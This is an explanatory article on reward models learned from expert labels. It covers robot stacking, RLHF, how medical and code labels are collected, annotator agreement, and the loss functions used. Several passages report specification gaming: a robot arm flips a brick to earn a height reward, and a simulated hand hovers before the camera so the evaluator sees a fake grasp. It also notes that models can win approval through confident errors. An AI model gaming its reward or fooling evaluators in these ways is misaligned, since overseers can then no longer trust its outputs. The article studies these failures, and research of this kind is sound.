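# Reward models trained on expert labels, and whether they hold when the data changes

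## What a learned reward is and why it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to get higher rewards. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but tasks such as stacking blocks or answering a medical question have no built-in score, so someone has to construct a reward before training can start.

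One way to construct a reward is to learn it from the judgements of people who are qualified to assess the task. They label a sample of behaviour, and engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict those labels. The reward model then scores the behaviour that nobody labelled. The judges only have to recognise good work, which is often much easier than defining it. But the system trains on predictions of their judgements, and those predictions can be wrong.

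### A robot arm and two blocks

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained a robot arm to stack a green block on a red one. Ten times a second, the arm's controller receives an *observation*, which consists of images from two cameras and readings from the arm's joints. It then outputs an *action*, which consists of six numbers that set how fast the gripper moves and turns, and a seventh that opens or closes the fingers. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. (In a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.) One attempt, or *episode*, lasts 200 steps, which is 20 seconds.

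Each step t also yields a reward r_t. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the many ways an episode can go. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 150 adds about 0.22 to the return. The formula contains nothing about blocks, so the designers have to express whatever they want through r_t.

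The obvious reward, 1 when the green block rests on the red one and 0 otherwise, can be 0 too often for an arm to learn from it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried this on a simulated arm with two Lego bricks, and on the full task the arm learned nothing. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never produces a stack, so the reward stayed at 0 and the arm had no successes to learn from. The usual remedy is *shaping*, which means rewarding partial progress. In their program, the reward was 0.125 for bringing the fingers near the first brick, 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack. The arm then learned to grasp, but it got no further until the team added terms that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the brick and the brick approached its target.

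Along the way, the shaped rewards led to unintended behavior. With one version, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. With another, it held on to the brick and never placed it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With a third, it flipped the brick over. This case became a standard example after Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retold it in *Specification gaming*. The program checked the height of the brick's underside, and turning the brick upside down lifts the underside without any grasp. Their post describes a reward for height, but a reply beneath its forum copy gives the more exact rule, a fixed reward once the underside passed 3 cm. It is easy to leave out a condition needed to close this loophole. Krakovna and colleagues note that the specification would also have to require that the top face be above the bottom face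 and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick.

A hand-written reward can still work. Popov and colleagues' final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that the plain success-or-nothing reward was enough if attempts began partway along a trajectory already known to succeed. But both results require a program that can detect whether the bricks are stacked. In simulation, the program can do this by comparing coordinates. On a real table, Popov and colleagues point out, locating the bricks may require extra instruments, and the arm that Cabi and colleagues trained had to handle objects of many shapes and sizes.

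People could score every step instead of programming a reward, but reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Cabi and colleagues had people label only a sample. For the stacking task, annotators watched 1,201 recorded episodes and marked, moment by moment, how far each had progressed towards the goal. A network trained on these marks then scored all of the stored episodes, about 37,900, and the policy learned from the scored recordings. On the real robot, it stacked successfully in 60% of trials with ordinary blocks, 40% with harder arrangements and 40% with green objects that were absent from the training data. Each condition had only ten starting positions, so the differences between these figures mean little. Still, the robot learned to stack from camera images without anyone programming a definition of a stack.

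### The standard, the label and the prediction

In such a system, "the reward" can mean three different quantities. Suppose a camera frame shows the green block on the edge of the red one, about to slide off. The designers would score the scene 0.3 if they could inspect it from every side. This score, under the standard they have in mind, is the *intended reward*. The annotator sees the frame from an angle that hides the overhang and scores it 0.9, which is the *expert label*. The reward model, trained on many such labels, outputs 0.8, and the policy trains on this prediction.

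Comparing 0.8 with 0.9 measures how well the network predicts the annotator, and the network does well by that measure. The calculation leaves out the 0.3. A real experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had a similar problem. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but Krakovna and colleagues recount that it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the human evaluator like a grasp. The evaluator gave an honest judgment that was wrong, and a network that predicted such labels perfectly would have reproduced the mistake.

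Outside experiments, there is usually no program that can compute the intended reward, which is why labels are needed. To test a learned reward, researchers choose a task with a known score and hide that score from the learner. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games and simulated robots, then graded the finished policies by the hidden score. They also ran a version with an artificial annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher hidden score. This removes human error from the labels, so any remaining shortfall must come from the network, the amount of data or the policy's training. For tasks with no score, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, they could only watch the result and judge it.

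### Held-out data and the assumption behind it

Reward models are trained by *supervised learning*. The training data are pairs of an input (a video frame, a clip, an answer) and a label. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the mismatch between its outputs and the labels. A large network can reduce the mismatch partly by memorising the training examples, so engineers keep some labelled examples out of training, called *held-out data*, and measure the error on those. Cabi and colleagues held out about a tenth of their labelled episodes. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and held out a fraction 1/e, roughly 37%, of the data for each.

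Held-out error estimates the error on future inputs, assuming that they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, meaning that the same process generates them with the same frequencies. A random split ensures that the held-out data meet this assumption, so it can make a model look better than it will be on inputs that differ. How the data are split determines which kinds of new input the test includes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built from customers' requests. The data were divided by customer, so that nobody's requests appeared in both the training and held-out sets. Held-out error then gives some indication of how the model will perform for new customers, but little indication of how it will perform on a different service, in a different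 language or in a different decade.

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moving a camera causes one, and so does a change in what users ask. Shift is normal for reward models because training changes the policy, which then behaves in ways the annotators never saw. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add that the scores need to be right even for situations the policy has not yet reached, because they have to steer it towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

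### Demonstrations as the alternative

If nobody can write the reward, an expert might demonstrate the task instead. The most direct way to use recordings of these demonstrations is *imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the demonstrator's observations as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. It needs no reward, but it does need consistent, competent demonstrations, and Cabi and colleagues observe that a cloned policy generally cannot outperform its demonstrator. About 15% of the human demonstrations they collected had failed at the task by the end of the episode. Failed attempts are bad examples to imitate, but with low labels they are useful for training a reward model, which also has to learn what failure looks like.

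*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the same demonstrations and infers a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would score well. A policy then trains on that reward and, as with a reward model, may do better than the person who supplied the data. This method learns the reward from what somebody did, whereas a reward model learns it from labels of how good something was. Many reward functions fit one set of demonstrations (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so inverse reinforcement learning needs further assumptions to choose among them. In 2019, Cabi and colleagues also considered it hard to apply to raw camera images.

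Both methods require somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. A person can hardly steer it but can see whether it is walking. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that there are exceptions. For example, judging a yes-or-no answer to a hard question is about as hard as giving one, though also asking for an explanation may make judging easier than answering. Where the assumption fails, expert labels have much less advantage over demonstrations.

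In practice, engineers combine the methods. The stacking arm's labelled episodes included demonstrations, and engineers usually train language models to imitate human-written answers before using a reward model.

### From short clips to language models

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems or with hand-coded descriptions of the situation. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their annotators compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned a reward that accounted for these choices, and the policy trained on that reward while annotators continued to make new comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The annotators were contractors, not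 experts, and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Using experts changes the value of the labels but not the method.

A year later Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general research programme, in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. In addition to their assumption about evaluation, they assumed that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. They did not present this as settled, and said that loopholes in the learned reward, which a policy could exploit, were possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

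Language models were a natural next use, since no program computes whether an answer is helpful. After earlier work on summaries and on continuing a text in a given style, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own outputs. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. The evaluators were largely the same group whose preferences had shaped the model, but labellers who had contributed no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate. The approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),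 became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

It is no longer the only method in use. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition September 2026), Lambert (2025) calls it "just one piece of post-training", the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Another method is reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the answer. In the simplest form, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) for questions with known solutions, the program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the correct one, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check can be a suite of tests.

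Engineers have good reasons to prefer such a check where one exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the program gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and lacks the gaps that a policy can find and exploit in a learned approximation. It advises making a task checkable whenever possible. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That is fair for a sum with one right answer but too strong for checkers in general, because a checker is also a hand-written reward, and the rule that rewarded a raised brick was a deterministic program too.

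The larger limit is that current methods do well in mathematics and coding but struggle to extend to open-ended work, according to *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025). *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) likewise finds that good rewards are hard to obtain where no reliable checker exists. Some researchers respond by building rewards from the model's own signals, such as its confidence, without any labels. Others train a reward model on problems whose answers can be checked. *OpenReward* (2025) does this for long-form tasks, using verifiable rewards on synthetic data to train a reward model that can call outside tools.

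## What experts are asked to label

An expert can label the same piece of work in several ways, and each way gives the reward model different information to learn from. Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight on and off since the morning and that his left arm aches. He asks whether he has pulled a muscle. The chatbot answers:

1. Chest tightness with an aching arm can come from the heart.
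2. Many people have chest pain at some point.
3. Because yours comes and goes, the heart is an unlikely cause.
4. Take a painkiller, rest, and see a doctor if it still hurts tomorrow.

Sentence 3 is wrong, because heart pain can come and go. Sentence 4 is dangerous, because a man with these symptoms needs emergency care. A physician might label the answer as follows:

| Form of label | What the physician records |
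|---|---|
| Score for the whole answer | 2 out of 10 |
| Progress value after each sentence | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Verdict on each step | right, neutral, wrong, wrong |
| Comparison | better than a second answer, which says it is certainly a muscle |
| Rubric of weighted criteria | names the heart as a possible cause (+5): met; tells him to get emergency help now (+10): not met; advises waiting (−8): met; total −3 |

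A single score is quick to give, but a score of 2 doesn't show whether the answer was dangerous or just badly written. Progress values, which rate how close each step is to the goal, show where an attempt went wrong. Cabi and colleagues had annotators draw these values as a curve and called the method reward sketching. They expected it to work poorly for walking, which goes in cycles, and for tasks where varying speed matters. It also suits written answers poorly, because a sentence of background doesn't clearly bring the answer closer to the goal or take it further away.

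Verdicts on individual steps are common in mathematics, as in the dataset PRM800K, and *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies them to medical reasoning. Here they mark sentence 3 as the point where the reasoning fails. But a harmless slip and a fatal one both count as "wrong", and an omission is hard to mark because there is no sentence to attach the verdict to.

A physician who compares two answers doesn't have to choose a numerical score. But the better answer can still be dangerous, as it is here, and the label doesn't show whether the physician preferred it for its safety or its style.

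A rubric can capture both what an answer leaves out and how serious its faults are. In HealthBench, a medical test built on rubrics, each item has a criterion, a mark for whether the answer met it, and a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A rubric misses whatever its writers did not think of, and its total depends on the weights they chose. If the rubric deducted 4 points instead of 8 for advising the man to wait, the answer above would score +1. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's writers chose and weighted their criteria without giving a clear rationale, and proposes deriving the items from clinical guidelines instead.

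### Who counts as an expert

There is no agreed threshold for who counts as an expert. *MedPAIR* (2025), a dataset of medical exam questions, used 36 physician trainees, who spent an average of 3.28 minutes on each question. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test for medical reward models, used three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. *ProMedical* (2026) required its ten physicians to have at least five years of practice, and they took about 30 minutes for each comparison.

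Expertise changes the label when a lay person can't see what makes the work good. Almost anyone can tell whether one block is resting on another, but a man with chest pain might well prefer the answer that attributes it to a muscle, even if that is wrong. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 7,034 medical comparisons whose existing labels mostly came from ordinary users. Three physicians relabelled each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians picked at random agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448/3). Physicians matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time. The gap is modest, and some of it may not come from medical knowledge, since a user who asked the question also knows what kind of answer they wanted.

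Annotators' education also matters. *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* trained separate classifiers on labels from people with different levels of education. Each classifier did best on test labels from its own group, even though people within a group agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 to 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The classifiers scored above 0.9 on their own group's labels, which the paper attributes partly to its cross-validation method. Still, the pattern suggests that a network can learn a group's standard from quite noisy labels.

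### Two datasets labelled by specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected to train reward models. About 46% are general requests. Labellers needed a relevant degree for the 4,918 comparisons in science and mathematics, software engineering work experience for the 8,857 on computer code, and fluency for the 8,063 in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of responses, rated the preferred one from "slightly better" to "much better", and gave a short reason.

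The dataset's agreement figure looks very high. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. The basic form of kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But before calculating it, the team kept only the three labels per pair that were closest to each other, and threw out pairs where even those three were far apart. So 0.89 describes the cleaned dataset, and two engineers judging a fresh pair would probably agree less.

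To see what the specialist labels added, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model on different parts of the data. They tested whether the models preferred the correct one of two answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Adding the science and code labels to the general ones raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.9% on RM-Bench and from 69.7% to 73.7% on JudgeBench. It also increased the number of comparisons by about three quarters, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the labellers' qualifications. The results from the science labels alone are stronger evidence, because a model trained on about a quarter as many comparisons as the general set scored slightly higher on RM-Bench (78.4%) and slightly lower on JudgeBench (68.9%). But the questions also differed, and the experiment did not have lay people and specialists label the same pairs.

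The team then trained a language model using scores from the reward model built on the general, science and code labels. This raised the language model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. Using an earlier NVIDIA reward model instead, which was trained on a smaller dataset without the specialist groups, raised it to 80.7.

Lyu and colleagues worked on requests for medical advice, which labellers for HelpSteer3 were told to skip. After physicians voted on each pair, a language model drafted a rubric that fitted their choice. One physician proposed corrections, and a second had to approve them. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000. Lyu and colleagues then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with another language model checking its answers against the rubrics.

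On HealthBench, the small model scored 40.6% before training, 46.9% after training on the uncorrected drafts and 51.0% after training on the corrected rubrics. But on the safety and ethics questions of a different medical test, the model trained on the drafts scored higher than the one trained on the corrected rubrics, 85.3% against 81.7%. This result does not fit well with the paper's claim that physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The drafts also drew on the physicians' votes, so the comparison measures only what their corrections added, not the full value of their judgement.

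### What disagreement does to attainable accuracy

Many researchers have assumed that a predictor can't be more accurate than the rate at which experts agree, so if two experts agree on 75% of comparisons, a predictor could reach at most 75% accuracy. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this belief and found that none of the papers asserting it cited a source.

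A short calculation shows why it is wrong. Assume that one answer in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75

This gives q ≈ 0.85. A network trained on many such labels can average out the mistakes in them. If it always found the better answer, it would match a new expert's label 85% of the time, more often than a second expert would, and it would match the majority vote of three experts 94% of the time.

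The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the pairs are so clear that all experts agree, and that experts split evenly on the other half. Two experts still agree on 75% of the pairs, but now no predictor can match a new expert more than 75% of the time, because any prediction on the evenly split pairs has only a 50% chance of matching.

Every other mixture falls between these cases. If a share p of the experts prefers the more popular answer in a pair, the best prediction matches a random expert with probability p, and two random experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The probability of agreement is never larger than p, so the best attainable accuracy is at least the agreement rate of 75%. Because the probability of agreement is a convex function of p, variation in difficulty between pairs can only lower the attainable accuracy from 85%.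 The agreement rate alone doesn't determine where in this range a dataset lies. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes a similar point about ranking, where the same agreement score can mean that people differ on the most important items or only on minor ones.

The 85% ceiling applies only to a predictor that doesn't know whose label it has to match. If two experts are each perfectly consistent but follow different standards, a predictor told which of them is judging could in principle match both every time. A real network can do worse than 75% if it has too few labels or lacks information that the experts used.

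*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two labellers who applied the same rule with random errors. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67 against the labellers, who reached only 0.58 against each other. The model's advantage shrank or disappeared when it lacked a variable that the labellers had used.

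Boguslav and Cohen found that a minority of the published systems they examined, 20 in all, scored higher than the agreement between their labellers. These 20 had a median score of 0.836, against a median agreement of 0.75. The median score across all the systems was 0.638, well below the median agreement.

Percentages of agreement also need care when one label is much more common than the other, because raters then agree more often by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of rubric decisions and that 77% of their verdicts were "met". Two people who ticked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36 for the physicians' 77.5% agreement,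 whereas it is 0.5 for 75% agreement on evenly balanced comparisons.

### Why experts disagree

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. The simplest cause is random error, which shows up when the same person labels the same item twice and gives different labels. In *Evolution of topics and hate speech in retweet network communities*, people repeated their own earlier label on 88% of tweets and matched another person's label on 79%. So if everyone had applied the same standard, about 12% of labels would still have differed, more than half of the observed disagreement. Collecting more labels per item reduces this error. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed work on language data and found that researchers rarely report how consistent individual labellers are.

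People can also agree on which work is better but use the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on which moments of a video showed more progress, but often not on how high to draw the curve. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored the same 168 images, and the strictest averaged 0.82 while the most lenient averaged 1.26. If each person labels different items, a reward model may learn differences in leniency as if they were differences in quality. Using comparisons or training only on the order of the scores avoids most of this problem.

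Disagreement is harder to deal with when experts have genuinely different standards. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026), eight physicians judged whether clinical choices promoted, violated or were neutral towards values. They agreed 59% of the time, and sometimes one physician saw a value promoted where another saw it violated. In HealthBench, disagreement was highest, at 30%, for items about seeking more context. In the chest-pain case, one physician might want the chatbot to ask about breathlessness, while another might think that any question delays the ambulance. Averaging their labels may produce a compromise view that neither physician holds.

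Experts can disagree about facts as well as values. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), expert agreement (alpha) was 0.926 on which evidence a system had selected, but only 0.512 on whether the system's statements were factual.

Errors that all experts share cause no disagreement, so agreement statistics cannot reveal them. How labels are collected can make such errors more likely. In *MedPRMBench*, pairs of physicians independently checked 1,000 cases of medical reasoning and reached a kappa of 0.691. But both physicians in a pair saw the same machine-proposed labels, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same proposal. Finding a mistake that all the physicians accept requires evidence from outside the group, such as the patient's later diagnosis.

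### Is an expert label ground truth?

Engineers often treat expert labels as "ground truth", which assumes that the expert sees everything that matters, has time to check it, and judges by the standard the designers intended. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects cases in which these assumptions fail.

The simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball is their example of an evaluator who could not see enough. A physician reading about chest pain has a similar problem, since she can't examine the man. Lyu and colleagues deal with this by changing what she judges. Where only an examination could settle the matter, their criteria require the answer to state its limits, avoid a firm diagnosis and send the person to the right clinician, all of which she can check from the text. This is a good solution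 for written advice, because the chatbot is missing the same information she is. It doesn't help with the hand, where the policy could earn a high reward by exploiting what the camera didn't show.

Labellers are often short of time as well. Casper and colleagues point out that those paid per example have a reason to cut corners. The 632 hours that Lyu and colleagues report come to about 5.4 minutes per example, shared between at least two physicians. *ProMedical* allowed more time, about half an hour per comparison, and had a senior physician settle disputes. Yet in an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. They also warn that a model can win approval by sounding confident when it is wrong.

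Engineers who labeled computer code for HelpSteer3 were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the right program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the score is low because JudgeBench counts only correctness. They argue that their labels are closer to real programming work and could be combined with data about correctness. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a label is right depends on the stated purpose.

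Developers can also look for labellers who already share their standard. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. This brings the labels closer to what the designers intended, but it leaves out people who would have judged differently.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, questions the assumption that a single true label exists. For many medical comparisons, it is hard to say whether one does. Lyu and colleagues used the majority vote of three physicians, which overruled one of them on 44.8% of the pairs. Some of the overruled physicians had presumably made a mistake and others had a defensible view of good care, but the final label is the same in both cases.

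## Training a network to predict the labels

A *loss function* is a formula that measures how badly a network's output fits a label. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many batches of labels. Scores, verdicts, comparisons and progress curves each need a different loss. In the formulas below, r(x) is the network's output for an input x, which can be a camera frame, a clip, or a prompt with an answer. All logarithms are natural.

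### Scores and verdicts

If the label is a score s, the usual loss is the squared error, (r(x) − s)². If the physician's 2 out of 10 for the chest-pain answer is rescaled to 0.2 and the network predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.09. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so one error of 0.4 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 0.1. It also trains the network to predict the mean when experts disagree. If one expert gives an answer 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.4.

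If the label is a verdict, such as whether the blocks are stacked, the network outputs a probability p. A function called the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure, the *cross-entropy* loss is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a frame that does show a stack, the loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.61 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The same loss works for steps of reasoning. With three possible verdicts (right, neutral, wrong), the network outputs three probabilities, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's verdict. If 70% of experts would pass a step, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. The output therefore estimates how experts would split, although its calibration on new data needs a separate check.

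### Comparisons

A comparison gives the network no number to predict. The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between the scores matters. In the form that *CDRRM* (2026) gives for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

and the loss is −log of the probability of the expert's actual choice. If the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted preference for A is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the expert chose A and 1.17 if she chose B. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a strength proportional to the probability the network gave to the wrong choice (here 0.31). Pairs that it already predicts confidently and correctly therefore have almost no effect.

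A video clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) scores clips this way in simulated control tasks. A single comparison shows which clip should have the higher total but not which steps account for the difference, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping clips.

The model makes strong assumptions about the experts. If they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, each score gap is 0.8. The gaps add up to 1.6, so the model predicts that the experts will prefer A to C 83% of the time. Experts who judge by different standards may not fit this pattern. The basic loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. And when all the labels for a pair favour A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, so the size of the gap depends partly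 on when training stops.

### Progress curves

Squared error is a poor choice of loss for the progress curves that Cabi and colleagues collected, because their annotators differed in how high they drew them. Suppose one annotator draws two frames at 0.3 and 0.7, another draws them at 0.4 and 0.8, and the network predicts 0.55 and 0.60. The squared errors total 0.0725 against the first annotator and 0.0625 against the second. No prediction can reduce both totals to zero, even though the annotators agree on the order of the frames.

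The team therefore trained the network on the order of frames within an episode. For two frames whose sketched values differ by more than 0.2, the ranking loss is

L_rank = max(0, r(lower frame) − r(higher frame) + 0.1)

This is a *hinge loss*, which is zero once the prediction meets a condition and grows in proportion to any shortfall. Here, the higher frame must score at least 0.1 more than the lower one. In the example, the loss is 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.05, whichever annotator drew the curve. If the network had predicted 0.55 and 0.65, the loss would have been zero.

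Ranking alone would allow the best moment of a failed attempt to score as high as a finished stack in another episode, because the loss never compares frames from different episodes. A second hinge loss prevents this. The annotators had been told to draw the curve inside a marked zone at the top whenever the goal was achieved, so that part of the scale had a shared meaning. A sketched value above 0.85 counts as success:

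L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r) for a successful frame, and max(0, r − 0.7) for an unsuccessful one

The total loss is L_rank + 10 L_success. In the example, both frames are unsuccessful and both predictions are below 0.7, so the total stays at 0.05. A successful frame predicted at 0.80 would add 10 × 0.10 = 1, twenty times as much. The heavy weight makes the boundary between success and failure the most important part of the curve to get right, so disagreement among annotators about that boundary does more damage than disagreement about the rest of the curve.

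### What the labels cannot determine

Adding 5 to both scores in the Bradley-Terry example gives 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, the predicted preference is still 0.69 and the loss is still 0.37. More comparisons would not determine the scores' absolute level, because each comparison depends only on a difference. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts.

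Comparisons may not determine the scale of the scores. Doubling the two scores would raise the predicted preference from 0.69 to 0.83, but only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of inconsistency among experts. A more general version is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where a larger β means more consistent experts. Doubling β while halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons show how far apart two options are, since experts disagree more about close pairs, while perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order. This result depends on experts making errors in exactly the way the formula assumes, which real people are unlikely to do.

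Another change, *potential shaping*, moves reward from one moment to another. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for taking action a in s and arriving in s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be 0.5 while the robot holds the green block and 0 otherwise, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. The arm now gains 0.5 when it grasps the block and loses 0.5 when it lets go. Over a whole episode these terms cancel, apart from the potentials at the start and the end. If the potential is zero at the end, all that remains is −Φ of the starting situation, which no policy can influence, so the best policy is the same as before. The hand-written reward that taught Popov and colleagues' arm to hold on to its brick had no such cancellation, because it paid for the grasp at every step.

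Skalse and colleagues prove that neither comparisons of complete episodes nor the exact total reward of every episode can rule out potential shaping. Comparing fragments of every length, including single steps and an empty fragment, would rule it out. Comparing fragments of one fixed length still leaves a constant undetermined, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises every fragment's total equally.

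| Undetermined change | Effect on the best policy | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to all answers to one prompt | None | When scores from different prompts are pooled |
| A constant added to every step | None if all episodes are equally long | When an episode can end early |
| All scores multiplied by a positive number | None | When another term, such as a KL penalty, counts against the score |
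| Potential shaping | None if the potential is zero at the end | When single steps are compared, or when learning speed matters |

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can do harm. Suppose an episode ends as soon as the blocks are stacked, and the learned reward is 1 too high at every step. With γ at 0.99, an arm that never finished would collect 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from the constant alone, which could easily exceed the reward for stacking. Cabi and colleagues' episodes had a fixed length unless the robot had to stop for safety, so this problem didn't arise in most of them.

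For language models, the greater risk comes from pooling scores across prompts. Both answers in a comparison normally respond to the same prompt, so the labels don't establish whether a 3 on a tax question is better than a 1 on a poem. An engineer who keeps every answer that scores above 2 may be selecting for certain prompts as much as for good answers. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constant offset between prompts but not differences in scale, so a prompt whose answers range from −5 to 5 will still have more influence than one whose answers range from 0 to 0.1. The scores may be roughly comparable because one network produces them all, but the comparisons do not guarantee it. The same problem arises when researchers average several reward networks. McKinney and colleagues normalised each network's outputs before averaging, which keeps a network with unusually large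 scores from dominating the average.

Demonstrations leave even more about the reward undetermined. Suppose pushing a block leaves it upright half the time and topples it half the time. A reward of 1 for upright and 0 for toppled averages 0.5, and so does the reverse, so both explain an expert's decision to push. On a slippery table where 90% of pushes topple the block, the first reward averages 0.1 and the second 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward inferred from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary wherever the environment's behaviour has changed. In this example, having the expert compare a clip of each outcome would have shown which reward was right.

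### From a pretrained model to a score

For text, engineers usually start with a pretrained language model, whose last layer outputs probabilities for the next word. They replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score, and train the whole network on the labels. The model has already learned a great deal about language from pretraining, so it mainly has to learn what the experts value from the labels.

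Cabi and colleagues trained a separate network for each robot task. Newer systems start from vision-language models, which process images and text together, so one network can judge different tasks, each specified by a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026) uses such a model with 4 billion parameters. It inserts a special marker after each video frame, reads the predicted progress there, and trains on progress, success and comparisons at the same time. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall in a comparison of 22 models, some of them much larger, though the same team built the benchmark. It also reports that accuracy varied widely between robots and between scenes.

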